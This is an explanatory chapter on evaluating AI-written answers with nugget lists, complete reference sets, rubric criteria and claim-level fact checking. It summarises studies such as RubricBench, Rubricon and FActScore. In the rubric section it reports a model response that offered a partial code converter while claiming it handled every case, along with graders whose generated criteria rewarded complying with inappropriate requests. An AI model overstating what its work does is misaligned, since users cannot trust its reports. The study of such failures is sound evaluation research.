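Only vital nuggets count towards recall, so the score depends on who decides which nuggets are vital. Lin and Demner-Fushman's 2005 paper gives the full list of nuggets for "What is the Cassini space probe?", eight vital and eight okay. The vital ones include the probe's 32 kilograms of plutonium and the rocket model. Among the okay ones are the protests over the risk of launching plutonium and the fact that three space agencies ran the project together. The two researchers disagreed with many of these labels and could not find a workable rule for telling a vital fact from an okay one.

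Lin and Demner-Fushman tested how much the labels marking nuggets as vital matter by changing them and rescoring the runs with POURPRE, their own program, which matches nuggets to answers by shared words. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders, −1 for reversed orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. For the 2004 runs, POURPRE's ranking had a τ of 0.813 with the official ranking when it used the original labels. The average was 0.797 with random labels, and τ was 0.765 with every label reversed. They concluded that system rankings are sensitive to differences of opinion about which nuggets are vital. Rankings had generally been more stable in similar experiments on document search. Even first place varied with the labels, with one run coming first in 814 of 1,000 random relabellings and another in 152.

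The labels caused a worse problem for individual questions. An answer with no vital nuggets has zero recall and therefore an F-score of zero, whatever else it contains. For the question about the F16 fighter plane, the only vital nugget was that the first F16s were built in 1974, so an otherwise thorough answer without that date scored zero. Lin and Demner-Fushman (2006), in *Will Pyramids Built of Nuggets Topple Over?*, found that the median score across all runs was zero on 22 of 50 questions in 2003, 41 of 64 in 2004 and 44 of 75 in 2005. Such questions do little to separate good systems from bad ones, because at least half the runs score zero.

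To address this, they had nine new assessors mark every nugget on the existing lists as vital or okay, which made ten sets of labels including NIST's. A nugget's weight is the number of people who called it vital, divided by the highest such number for that question. They called the result a nugget pyramid, after a similar scheme for grading summaries. Here is the list for AARP, an American organisation for people over 50:

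| Nugget | NIST label | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Largest seniors' organisation | vital | 1.0 |
| Membership starts at 50 | vital | 0.9 |
| More than 30 million members | vital | 0.8 |
| Largest dues-paying organisation | vital | 0.7 |
| Volunteers do most of the work | okay | 0.2 |
| Spends heavily on research and education | okay | 0.1 |
| Receives millions for product endorsements | okay | 0.1 |
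| Receives millions from product endorsements | okay | 0.1 |
| Shortened its name to attract baby boomers | okay | 0.0 |

Recall becomes the total weight of the nuggets in the answer divided by the total weight of the list, here 3.9. An answer that mentions only the volunteers and the research spending had a recall of zero under the old rule and now gets 0.3 ÷ 3.9, or 0.08. (Two of the nuggets are nearly identical. NIST's assessors wrote these lists as working notes for themselves, not for other readers.)

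Rankings based on NIST's labels had an average correlation (τ) of 0.896, 0.920 and 0.884 in the three years with rankings based on the nine other assessors' labels. Rankings based on the ten-person pyramid had an average correlation of 0.936, 0.941 and 0.927 with those based on each individual's labels. Part of this increase is automatic, because each person's labels make up a tenth of the pyramid. Adding a second assessor significantly improved the correlation in statistical tests, but adding more than two brought no further significant gain.

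With enough assessors, the number of questions with a median of zero fell to 17, 23 and 27. Lin and Demner-Fushman recommend about five people, since further votes change little. Voting takes little effort because the assessors make snap judgments without reading any documents, but the votes only reweight the facts already on the list. The two researchers acknowledge that extra voters can't add an important fact the first assessor missed.

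### A third category for mistakes

A list of vital and okay facts does not cover what an answer should not say. *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Dietz, 2026) describes a tool with three categories of nuggets. An answer missing a "must-have" nugget is unacceptable. "Should-have" nuggets are important but not essential. "Avoid" nuggets describe content that is wrong, off-topic or otherwise unwanted, and an answer loses credit for containing them.

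An expert using the tool reads system outputs in random order, with the system names hidden, and highlights passages or types notes about what matters. In Dietz's example, about the demand for avocados, the expert highlights a passage on criminal groups in Mexico's avocado industry and adds a note about rising crime. A language model then turns the passage and note into one clearly worded nugget, which the expert can edit. A preview shows which outputs the model would match to the nugget, with quotations. A nugget that matches no outputs may be worded too specifically, and one that matches all of them won't separate the better systems from the rest.

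Dietz has the person go first because people who see a machine's suggestion before forming their own view tend to accept it. For the same reason, Dietz does not let the model propose its own nuggets.

Finally, the expert checks whether the ranking of systems agrees with their informed judgment, and can change the weight of each category. Dietz recommends using this step to find out whether a low-ranked system left out useful information or the list is missing something the system included. This is a useful check, but an expert who keeps adjusting weights until the ranking looks right will end up with a score that repeats their first impression, so it would be safer to make these adjustments on pilot outputs and then freeze the list. The tool is a prototype, and Dietz reports no trial comparing its lists with ones made in other ways. Avoid nuggets catch only the mistakes somebody thought to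 write down.

### Listing every acceptable answer

The other kind of complete reference contains every acceptable answer. TREC's list questions, such as "List the names of chewing gums", needed this kind. According to Voorhees, assessors combined all the correct answers that any system had returned with those they had found while writing the question. The 55 lists for 2004 had 8.8 answers on average and at most 41. With such a list, precision can be calculated directly as the share of returned items that are correct and distinct, without a substitute based on length.

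*DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to AI agents that search the web. Its 900 prompts each have an answer set meant to be complete. For one prompt, the correct answer is every country with one to two million people, a life expectancy of at least 75 and a measles immunisation rate of at least 85%, according to World Bank data for 2023. An answer is fully correct only if it names every country in the set and no others.

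To check the sets, three reviewers researched each question without seeing the stored answer, and then compared results. If the results differed, someone had to determine whether the stored answer needed updating, a reviewer was wrong, or the prompt was ambiguous. Gupta and colleagues removed the ambiguous prompts. This thorough procedure works because the questions are so tightly specified. Reviewers can check a list of countries against the World Bank's table, but they have no similar reference for what belongs in a report on why some of those countries vaccinate more children than others.

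Translations should in principle be easier to grade than reports, because acceptable translations of a sentence differ in wording but share a meaning. In *HyTER*, Dreyer and Marcu (2012) tried to encode every correct English translation of 102 Arabic and 102 Chinese sentences, which averaged 24 words. Annotators entered alternatives for short phrases, and a program combined these into a network in which every path is one full translation.

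A few alternatives for each part of a phrase combine into many wordings. For a Spanish phrase meaning "the Italian prime minister Silvio Berlusconi", an annotator might enter five terms for "prime minister", two ways to name him, two ways to attach "Italian", and three ways to arrange the parts. These twelve entries produce 5 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 60 wordings. For a full sentence, one annotator's network contained a median of 1.5 million translations from Arabic and 5.2 million from Chinese. When Dreyer and Marcu merged all the annotators' networks phrase by phrase, the medians rose to 210 billion and 850 billion.

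Each annotator needed 2 to 2.5 hours per sentence, and Dreyer and Marcu recommend two or three annotators, so each sentence takes 4 to 7.5 hours in total. The 102 sentences in one language come to about 2,450 words, the length of a short report. Covering them would take roughly 400 to 765 hours, and would capture only the different ways of wording the same content.

Even these networks, with their billions of stored translations, did not cover everything a competent translator might write. Dreyer and Marcu compared them with independent translations by other people, and counted the word changes needed to turn each one into the nearest translation in the network. On average, the changes were 19% of the length for Arabic and 34% for Chinese. About half of the changes were trivial, such as an optional "the", "this" for "that", or a different spelling of a name.

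HyTER was still useful because it measures the distance to the nearest stored translation and doesn't require an exact match. Machine translations were on average almost twice as far from the networks as human ones, a clearer separation than other automatic measures gave. HyTER also ranked five Chinese-English systems in the same order as human raters, which BLEU did not. A pass/fail rule requiring an exact match would have failed many of the human translators. An incomplete list can support a graded score reasonably well, but it is a poor basis for rejecting outputs.

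### Omissions and ageing

The effect of an omission depends on how the evaluator uses the reference. If a true fact is missing from a nugget list, an answer that states it gets no credit and uses up some of its length allowance. If an item is missing from a supposedly complete set of answers, as in DeepSearchQA, an answer that names it loses precision and can't be graded fully correct. The second omission is worse because the claim of completeness causes the more thorough system to be penalised.

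A reference answer that was complete when written can also be wrong two years later. One test set from 2023 stores China as the answer to which country has the most people, so a model that now answers India gets no credit. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) examined five popular question sets published between 2017 and 2023. They selected the questions whose answers change over time and compared the stored answers with current ones found by searching the web. By July 2025, between 24% and 64% of the stored answers to these questions were out of date, depending on the set.

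These figures are approximate. When people checked a sample of the search results, about one in ten did not accurately reflect the evidence found, so some references would be wrongly counted as outdated. The percentages also cover only the time-sensitive questions in each test set. The effect on scores is still considerable. Ministral-8B, a small model that had no part in finding the current answers, gave the up-to-date answer and was marked wrong on 14% to 18% of these questions. Models with recent knowledge lose the most points, though evaluators would want to reward them.

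The easiest way to keep a reference answer from going out of date is to put a date or a fixed source in the question. The answer to "Which country had the most people in 2020?" should change only if the data are revised. Gupta and colleagues did this for all their prompts. It is less practical for a report on current research, where the user has asked for up-to-date information. The reference for such a report needs an expiry date and someone to review it.

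### Errors in the reference

Some references are wrong from the start, even when experts write them. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, with solutions, from specialists. A world expert could typically solve one in about a day or less. To avoid arguments over whether two formulas were equivalent, Chandra and colleagues asked for numerical answers that were hard to guess.

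OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra appeared to get several problems wrong when first graded. Chandra and colleagues went back to the experts, who found subtle errors in their own solutions. In every such case, Astra's answer agreed with the corrected solution. Its final score was 49 out of 50. If the evaluators had trusted the original solutions, they would have marked correct answers wrong and reported these failures as limits of the model.

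Errors in reference answers matter more as models improve. If 4 of 100 reference answers are wrong, a model that gets half the problems right loses about two points, which is small compared with the 50 it loses through its own mistakes. A perfect model scores 96%, and all four of its apparent mistakes are errors in the reference.

Chandra and colleagues found these errors because a strong model disagreed with the solutions, so this method would miss any mistake that the model and the expert both made. They are unlikely to reach the same wrong answer by chance when the numbers are this hard to guess, but they could if both relied on the same faulty formula, or if the expert had used an AI tool, as some did. Two of the problems also left a convention unspecified, so Chandra and colleagues widened the key to accept the choices they saw in the agents' answers. A later model that makes another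 reasonable choice could still fail.

Physics tests seem to have many such errors. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists audit six tests and sort the apparent failures into errors by the model, errors by the grader, and faults in the question or reference. On three tests drawn from existing exercises and exams, only 4 of 152 audited failures were errors by the model. After the audit, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-written questions, rose from 47.3% to 78.7%.

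That last rise depends on whether the auditors were right about the questions they removed. They looked only at questions that the model had failed on every attempt and removed the faulty ones, leaving 116 of 202. Faulty questions that the model happened to "pass" stayed in. If the model had scored nothing on the removed questions, removing them would by itself have raised its score to about 82%. The result for CMT-Benchmark, a test in condensed matter physics, is stronger evidence because the auditors repaired 29 of the 50 questions and dropped only one, and the grading method stayed the same. The model's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%.

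### Repairing a reference

Recruiting better experts does not always help. For *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) recruited PhD-level specialists to judge whether claims in AI-written research reports were true. Each had published in the field, proposed the research questions, and chosen the reports they felt most confident about. A quarter of the claims were hidden tests with known answers, and the researchers had planted an error in four out of five of these. Working alone, the specialists judged only 60.8% of the hidden tests correctly.

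Huang and colleagues then made the reference open to challenge. Each label came with a written reason. When a model's verdict differed from a label, the model had to submit its verdict with evidence, and an expert compared the two arguments. If the model's argument was stronger, the label was changed before the model was scored. Over four rounds with increasingly capable models, accuracy on the hidden claims rose to 90.9%.

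This result appears to conflict with Dietz's warning about people who accept whatever a machine suggests. The specialists had at least formed their own view before they saw the model's, as Dietz recommends. But their higher accuracy does not show how carefully they weighed the arguments, because agreeing with a model that is usually right would also have raised accuracy. A fairer test would include challenges that are persuasive but wrong, and count how many the specialists accept.

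The written reasons are worth copying whatever the answer turns out to be, because they show a later reviewer which source or step of the argument to check, which a bare label does not. Revisions also have to follow the rule that a reference stays frozen during a comparison. Huang and colleagues give each revision a version number and report every result with the version it used. An evaluator who does this also has to keep the old models' outputs to regrade them under the new version.

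## Writing narrow pass/fail checks

Narrow checks don't need a complete reference, but each criterion has to be worded so that a grader can decide it without judging the rest of the output. "Explains how African rulers contributed to the trade" does not work as a criterion because the grader would have to decide what counts as an explanation. Writing narrow checks mostly means replacing such phrases with statements that different graders will read the same way.

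### Rules for a single criterion

*Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes and revises criteria automatically. The system's language model receives a style guide that would work equally well for human writers.

**Each criterion should test one requirement.** The guide's example of a bad criterion is "Includes the Greek alphabet and states that it has 24 letters". An answer that gives the alphabet but not the number fails, just like an answer that gives neither. Two separate criteria would tell these answers apart. The guide allows one criterion to cover several facts if each is useless alone, such as the latitude and longitude of a building. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026), which also has a model write criteria, warns against the opposite mistake of splitting one requirement into several criteria. If all criteria count equally, an answer gains or loses several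 points for the same thing.

Criteria in *Rubricon* need to be **self-contained** because the grader sees the output and a single criterion, but not the task or the other criteria. The grader can't use "States that the P/E is 22.2" because it doesn't specify the company or year for the price-to-earnings ratio. The improved version names T-Mobile and 2024. For the same reason, a criterion can't refer to something "listed above".

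A grader should be able to decide each check from the evidence supplied. A grader who has never seen the 2021 film *Dune* can't check whether an answer names its male lead, but can check whether it names Timothée Chalamet. A criterion that asks for a figure without giving the right one is worse. "Gives the number of captives that Dahomey sold" would pass any number, including an invented one, and would fail an honest answer that says the records are incomplete. Tkachenko and colleagues therefore let a criterion require a specific figure or name only if it appears in the task, follows from the task by ordinary reasoning, or is common knowledge.

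Criteria should leave room for other good answers. *Rubrics on Trial* tells its model not to require extra length, formatting or a particular solution when the task leaves these open. A short answer that does the job should be able to pass every criterion. *Rubricon*'s quick test is to try to think of a wrong answer that would pass the criterion and a right answer that would fail it. For example, an answer that calls Dahomey a Portuguese port would pass "Mentions Dahomey", and a good answer about the Asante kingdom would fail it.

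Published criteria don't always follow such rules. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) audited 300 criteria from published datasets and removed about 6% of the source criteria as ambiguous or unverifiable.

### Things to show and things to avoid

A criterion can describe something the output should contain or something it should not. Criteria of the second kind, such as "does not recommend the wrong medicine", are useful for catching mistakes that models often make, but an empty answer would pass them.

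In one *Rubricon* example, a user asks whether over-the-counter medicine is enough for a friend who has eaten peanuts, has a swollen throat and can hardly breathe. The first set of generated criteria included one requiring the answer to state that such medicine is not enough, and another requiring it not to describe the medicine as adequate treatment. A later step removed the second criterion, along with several other "does not" criteria, because a weak or evasive answer could pass them. The correlation between the ranking of eight models' answers and their ranking under physicians' criteria then rose from 0.420 to 0.925. This example was chosen as an illustration. Across four benchmarks, the same step raised the average correlation only from 0.395 to 0.408, and it also removed other kinds of bad criteria.

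One of the deleted negative criteria ruled out advice that could make the friend worse, such as telling him to walk or run. Without it, an answer could give all the right instructions, add a dangerous one, and still pass. It seems better to write the positive version wherever one exists and to keep a negative criterion for any mistake that would do real harm. A pass on that negative criterion is informative only if the answer also passes the positive ones.

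### Three bad criteria rewritten

| Draft | Problem | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| States that African rulers sold war captives and received guns | Compound | (a) States that African rulers sold captives taken in war. (b) States that African rulers received firearms in exchange for captives. |
| Gives a balanced account of the rulers' role | Subjective | States that some African rulers opposed the slave trade or refused to take part in it. |
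| Gives the most up-to-date approval status of GLP-1 drugs for migraine | Depends on when the grader checks | States that US regulators had not approved GLP-1 drugs for treating migraine as of October 2024. |

GPT-4o's answer to the triangle-trade question mentions guns, but the NIST annotator found no mention of war captives. The answer therefore fails the compound criterion, while under the two rewritten criteria it passes on guns and fails on war captives.

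The rewritten "balanced" criterion is easier to grade but less demanding, because a slanted answer can pass by adding one sentence about the rulers who refused. Judging whether an account comes across as fair requires descriptive annotation.

The criterion about GLP-1 drugs, which doctors prescribe for diabetes and weight loss, adapts an example from the *Rubricon* guide. The date keeps the criterion true if regulators approve the drugs later, but the question given to the model needs the same date.

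### Before or after seeing outputs

Criteria written from the task alone can't favour particular outputs that the writer has read. In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had annotators write criteria after seeing only the user's instruction, which is often enough to reveal unstated requirements. A walking tour for elderly visitors, for instance, needs rest breaks and accessible routes. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) describes a similar safeguard for checking automated grading. Annotators read the question and an expert's solution, write their own criteria and grade the model's answer with them before they see the automated criteria and score.

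Criteria writers also have good reason to look at model outputs. According to *RubricHub* (2026), criteria that a model writes from the question alone tend to become generic or fail to reflect what real outputs contain, so its method also gives the model a sample response. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) describes deriving criteria from differences between responses. The criteria added to a human-written set included requirements that details be supported by evidence, and penalties for answers that list too many things. Few people would think to penalise long lists before seeing a model use them to gain points.

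Sample outputs can also lead people to write criteria that demand too much. Tkachenko and colleagues compared responses with an expert's answer and turned the flaws they found into criteria. They report that these criteria tended to require the expert's particular details and choices, which would penalise other valid answers. Experts can also demand too much when they write criteria themselves. *FinAutoRubric* (2026) observes that the expert criteria in FrontierFinance, a test of financial research, list many facts that the question does not request.

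A sensible compromise is to write the first criteria from the task alone, then add others after the pilot only if the task justifies them. The pilot outputs should preferably come from models outside the comparison. Zhang and colleagues did something similar when they tested their finished criteria on responses they had held back.

*Rubricon* also includes a way to add criteria without outputs from the models under test. A language model writes the weakest plausible answer that still passes every criterion. A reviewer model that hasn't seen the criteria lists the answer's faults, and another step turns the relevant ones into new criteria. Across the four benchmarks, this raised the average correlation with rankings under expert criteria from 0.362 to 0.388. Checking that the criteria covered every explicit request in the task had not changed the average. The correlations are modest throughout,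 but people could easily follow the same steps by hand.

### How one large set of criteria was made

*ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides criteria for grading "deep research" systems, which search the web and write long reports. It has 101 prompts and 2,593 criteria, with 20 to 43 per prompt. Three people worked on each prompt. One wrote the prompt and its criteria, a second sent them back with comments until both were satisfied, and a third made a final independent check. They did not start from a language model's drafts, for the same reason that Dietz has the person go first. These "experts" had strong technical backgrounds and chose subjects they knew, but they were not specialists in each prompt's field.

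The criteria cover explicit requests, implicit requirements, synthesis of sources, use of references, quality of writing, and following instructions such as a word limit. Implicit requirements are the hardest to justify. Sharma and colleagues give the example of a prompt to explain a medical treatment, where a good answer would also mention side effects or costs. Most readers would want to know the side effects, but it is less clear that an answer should fail for omitting costs.

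Separating mandatory from optional criteria, much like separating vital from okay nuggets, helps with such cases. The writers gave each criterion a weight from −5 to 5, with 4 and 5 marking the mandatory ones. Criteria that describe faults have negative weights, so graders need to know that marking one "satisfied" lowers the report's score.

### Short examples help and long rewrites hurt

Sharma and colleagues also tested how the wording of a criterion affects grading. Many of their criteria include a few examples in brackets, such as the name of a relevant study or policy. They compared the original criteria with a version without the examples, and with a version that a language model had rewritten to be more detailed. The measure was agreement between a model grader and human experts, expressed as a macro F1 score. This is an F-score calculated separately for each type of verdict and then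 averaged, and 1 means perfect agreement. These are the results for pass/fail verdicts:

| System that wrote the reports | Examples removed | Original criteria | Rewritten by a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.696 | 0.724 | 0.508 |
| Gemini | 0.733 | 0.760 | 0.564 |
| OpenAI | 0.709 | 0.721 | 0.528 |

The short examples raised agreement by 1.2 to 2.8 points, while the rewriting lowered it by 19.3 to 21.6 points. The benefit of examples was small but consistent, and it also appeared when graders could give partial credit. The grader's instructions described the examples as a correct but incomplete list. Without that description, a grader could easily fail a good answer for naming a different study.

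The large drop is good evidence against making criteria longer and more demanding, but it doesn't show whether a model could improve them by making them shorter or clearer. The rewriting instructions called for a single sentence of about 100 words, with extra examples, definitions, boundary conditions and any "missing" information, so a rewritten criterion could demand much more than the original. The experts also seem to have graded only against the original wording, in which case the model and the experts were applying different criteria.

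### Human criteria against generated ones

*RubricBench* measures how much grading depends on who writes the criteria. It has 1,147 pairs of responses, and a grader has to pick the response in each pair that people preferred. Two annotators independently wrote yes-or-no criteria for each instruction, and a senior reviewer combined them, keeping only what both supported. Most sets have four to six criteria.

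Zhang and colleagues had each model grade the pairs without criteria, with criteria it wrote itself, and with the human criteria. The table shows the percentage of pairs for which four of the seven models chose the preferred response.

| Grader | No criteria | Its own criteria | Human criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
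| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |

Guessing would give 50%, so GPT-5.1 did little better than chance with its own criteria. All seven models scored 22 to 28 points higher with human criteria than with their own. On a sample of 100 pairs, human graders also did worse with generated criteria, choosing correctly 61% of the time with criteria written by Gemini and 92% with human criteria. The models' low scores therefore came mostly from the criteria rather than from how the models applied them.

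Writing more criteria didn't help. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell slightly, from 48.0% to 46.8%, when the number of generated sets rose from 4 to 32. Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% with just two randomly chosen human criteria, compared with 58.0% with a full set of criteria it had written itself.

Zhang and colleagues then compared the generated criteria with the human ones. Five methods of generating criteria recovered between 26% and 54% of the human criteria, and between 54% and 76% of the criteria they generated matched no human criterion. A generated criterion counted as a match only if it would accept and reject essentially the same responses as a human one. The paper calls the share of unmatched criteria a hallucination rate. "Irrelevance rate" is closer, but even that may be too harsh, because the share would include sensible requirements that the annotators had overlooked. A language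 model judged the matches, and it agreed with a person on 79% of a sample of 200.

The pairs were also chosen to be hard. Many had complicated instructions, a worse response that was longer, better formatted or more confident, or a right conclusion that could hide faulty reasoning. Models whose judgments are easily swayed by presentation will do badly on such a set. The gap of 22 to 28 points is a reason for caution with difficult cases, but it would probably be smaller for ordinary pairs.

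### When the criteria reward the wrong answer

One user in the test asked for Java code to convert SQL queries to MongoDB's query language, and wanted it to "handle all the cases". The two systems differ too much for that to be realistic. The human criteria required the response to acknowledge this, say which kinds of query it supports, and provide code for those. The generated criteria were written as if the code could handle every case. They also required a particular library and program structure, neither of which the user had requested.

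One response offered a partial converter and claimed that it handled everything. The other explained that full conversion was not feasible and proposed a limited version. A grader using the human criteria accepted the honest response and rejected the other. A grader using the generated criteria did the opposite, failing the honest response because it was incomplete. Each generated criterion may have looked reasonable, but none covered whether the task was possible.

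An honest response must still do some of the task. For the same instruction, a grader with human criteria chose a response whose conversion code consisted only of comments, a choice Zhang and colleagues count as a mistake.

Another case is more debatable. A user asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year", without giving an interest rate. The human criteria required the response to point out the missing information, ask for it, and avoid calculating from a guess. The generated criteria rewarded correct arithmetic, so a response that assumed 3% passed and one that asked for the rate failed. But a user might well prefer a response that asks for the rate and also gives an example clearly labelled as assuming 3%. The *Rubricon* instructions are nearly the opposite of the human criteria, because they flag criteria that reward "I don't know" over reasonable assumptions. As with refusals,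 the guideline has to specify which behaviour should pass for the given task.

The most serious reversals involved requests that a model should refuse. On the safety pairs, Gemini 3 Flash chose correctly 89% to 91% of the time with human criteria but 25% to 29% of the time with generated ones, which is far worse than guessing. In the printed example, the generated criteria tested whether the response had carried out every part of an inappropriate request.

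### Later attempts to close the gap

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Support Vector Rubrics*, nearly closed the gap on this test three months later. They attribute the earlier results to models writing general criteria for good answers, such as clarity and completeness, which both responses in a close pair may satisfy. They instead showed a model many pairs with a known preference and asked it what distinguished the better response. They collected the answers in a shared bank of criteria. For each new task, a small program picks six criteria from the bank using only the prompt, so the criteria can't be fitted to the responses being graded.

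The open model GPT-OSS-120B graded with 59.0% accuracy using its own criteria, 82.8% using the bank, and 83.1% using human criteria. The largest remaining gap was on safety, where accuracy was 83.8% with the bank and 92.5% with human criteria. GPT-5.4, a newer model, still reached only 60.3% with criteria it wrote itself.

This is a strong result, but the pairs used to build the bank came from HelpSteer3, a collection that also supplied some of the *RubricBench* pairs. Although Sun and colleagues removed examples with overlapping text, the bank may still have learned preferences particular to that collection. Their method also needs tens of thousands of human preferences, even though nobody has to write criteria. *Rubricon*, which uses no such preferences, reached 59.8% in October 2026. That figure isn't directly comparable, because it covers only the comparisons in which the two responses'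 scores clearly differed, but it suggests that the problem remains for an evaluator without preference data.

Training on preferences may also introduce a new fault. Kawabata and Sugawara (2026), in *C2*, trained a small model to write criteria that steer a grader towards the preferred response. They then examined 80 sets of criteria written before training and 80 written after, without knowing which were which. A set could have more than one fault.

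| Fault | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 27 | 4 |
| Irrelevant criteria | 21 | 10 |
| Missing key requirements | 17 | 8 |
| Over-constrained | 10 | 15 |
| Contradictory | 3 | 3 |
| No fault found | 28 | 42 |

An over-constrained set includes a requirement beyond the scope of the prompt. The rise from 10 to 15 is small enough to be chance, but Kawabata and Sugawara offer a plausible reason for it. When a model writes criteria to separate two responses, it may turn a detail found in only one of them into a requirement. Such a criterion is clear and easy to grade, so annotators could agree on it perfectly while failing good answers. To find this fault, someone has to compare the criterion with the task.

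Bad criteria can be worse than none. In another experiment in the same paper, a grader based on the small model Qwen3-8B chose correctly 61.0% of the time without criteria, 74.7% with good ones and 49.3% with poor ones. GPT-5 had sorted the criteria into good and poor partly by how well they separated the preferred response from the other, so the sorting itself produced some of that difference. Still, an evaluator short of time would do better to write three criteria carefully than to generate twenty without checking them.

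### What a passed check leaves open

Even several narrow checks together can miss errors, because each one tests only part of the output. This answer to the triangle-trade question passes all three of the rewritten criteria about African rulers: "In the 1950s, African rulers sold prisoners of war to Chinese merchants in exchange for guns, although some rulers refused to take part." It states that they sold captives taken in war, that they received firearms in exchange, and that some refused. But the date is wrong by centuries, and the buyers are wrong too.

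The evaluator could add a criterion about the buyers and another about the date, but the next answer might get the destination wrong instead.

Long reports leave far more room for errors that no criterion checks. The Gemini reports in the *ResearchRubrics* test averaged about 7,500 words, and the prompts had about 26 criteria each, or roughly one for every 290 words. A report could satisfy every criterion and still contain dozens of false statements.

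## Dealing with claims that no criterion covers

An evaluator can ignore statements that no criterion covers, penalise length, write criteria for foreseeable errors, or split the output into claims and check each one against evidence.

A grader can reasonably ignore claims that no criterion covers if nobody will rely on them, as when a program takes one figure from the output and discards the rest. Ignoring them makes little sense in a report, whose readers may act on any sentence. Criteria that name mistakes to avoid catch common or dangerous ones, but nobody can list everything a model might invent.

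A length penalty works much like the character allowance for nuggets. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), answers on HealthBench Professional, a test of medical answers for clinicians, lose 1.47 points out of 100 for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. GPT-6 Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, which lowered its score from 68.2 to 64.7. The penalty offsets the advantage of long answers, which have more chances to meet a criterion. An earlier system card, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), says that OpenAI set the penalty's size by running several models at different levels of wordiness. The size therefore reflects how much length raises scores and, like the allowance, does not depend on whether the extra text is true.

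### Checking the output's own claims

Splitting the output is the only one of the four methods that tests whether the uncovered statements are true. It has six steps:

1. Split the output into claims. "Edward Hopper was born in Nyack in 1882" contains a place and a date.
2. Make each claim self-contained, as with criteria. "He finished it in 1942" becomes "Edward Hopper finished *Nighthawks* in 1942".
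3. Discard what nobody can check, such as opinions and greetings. The method in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) also identifies sentences with several plausible readings when the context doesn't show which one is right.
4. Look for evidence on each remaining claim, in a fixed source or on the web.
5. Give a verdict: supported, contradicted, or not enough evidence.
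6. Divide the number of supported claims by the number of claims checked.

If the output cites sources, the grader should judge the claim and the citation separately, because a citation can fail while the claim is true. In *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), a test of AI-written investment research, one report stated that the UK competition regulator closed an investigation into Amazon in February 2024, but the government page it cited gives the date as 3 November. Another correctly put Synopsys's purchase of Ansys at $35 billion but cited a page that never existed. Overall, 10% to 20% of the claims could not be verified from their citations. Under the grading instructions in *CompareDR* (2026), graders give separate verdicts on the citation and the fact, and may not treat a failed search as a contradiction.

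### A ten-claim answer

Suppose a short biography of Hopper makes ten claims, and the checker finds support for eight. He was born in 1882, in Nyack; he studied at the New York School of Art; he married the painter Josephine Nivison; he painted *Nighthawks*; it shows a diner at night; it belongs to the Art Institute of Chicago; and he died in 1967. The other two claims, that he stopped painting in 1950 and that he made *Nighthawks* "in Paris in 1925 for a French collector", are false. The biography scores 8 ÷ 10, or 80%.

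The sentence about Paris contains three false details. If the splitter makes the place, the year and the buyer separate claims, the answer has twelve claims and scores 8 ÷ 12, or 67%. If it instead splits each of the eight true claims in two, for example by adding "Hopper was a painter" to "Hopper painted *Nighthawks*", the same answer scores 16 ÷ 18, or 89%.

It isn't obvious whether three wrong details should count as one error or three. They can mislead a reader in three ways, but they may all come from confusing the painting with another one. *Characterizing Deep Research* (2025) proposes a scoring rule that avoids counting such a mistake three times. It multiplies the score of each main claim by the share of its supporting claims that are right, so a false main claim scores zero once, however many supporting claims it has. To apply the rule, someone still has to decide which claims are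 the main ones.

### The origin of the method

The best-known early version is *FActScore*, for which Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) had three systems write biographies of 183 people. A model drafted a split of each biography into single facts, freelancers revised it, and other freelancers checked the facts against English Wikipedia. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, 71.5%.

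The agreement and cost figures are also dated. Two freelancers judged the same facts for a tenth of the data and agreed on 96%, 90% and 88% of them for the three systems. A biography contained 26 to 41 facts on average and cost $4 to check. Min and colleagues therefore built an automatic version, which came within 2 points of the human score for each system when they chose the best variant for that system. This result is weaker than it sounds because errors in opposite directions cancel out in an average. Marking every fact at random gives a score of 50%, only 7.5 points from the human score for InstructGPT.

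An unsupported fact is not always false. Among 30 unsupported facts from PerplexityAI, 13 contradicted a sentence in Wikipedia, while 7 were judged unsupported from the page as a whole, often because Wikipedia did not mention them. Annotators had mislabeled another 3.

SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator of 2024, replaced Wikipedia with Google searches and used GPT-3.5 to run the checks, as *HalluLens* (2025) describes. It also added a target number of supported facts, K, so that a system could not do well by saying very little. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) sets out the calculation. Precision is still the share of supported claims, but recall now depends on the target:

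recall at K = supported claims ÷ K, or 1 if that is larger than 1

F1@K is the F-score with β = 1, which gives precision and recall equal weight.

The Hopper biography has a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.89 with K = 8, but a recall of 0.125 and an F1 of 0.22 with K = 64. Choosing K means judging how much readers want, and the choice can decide the ranking. *HalluLens* reports that Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision, 92.8%, but an F1@64 of only 73.5, compared with 95.0 for GPT-4 Turbo. Recall based on K differs from recall against a nugget list because any supported claim counts towards K, including claims nobody needed.

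SAFE is poorly suited to specialised reports. *DeepFact* introduces a verifier that reads whole documents instead of search snippets. This verifier was 27.5 percentage points more accurate than SAFE on claims from AI-written research reports. Some of that lead may come from the test, since verifiers of this kind also proposed corrections to the test's labels.

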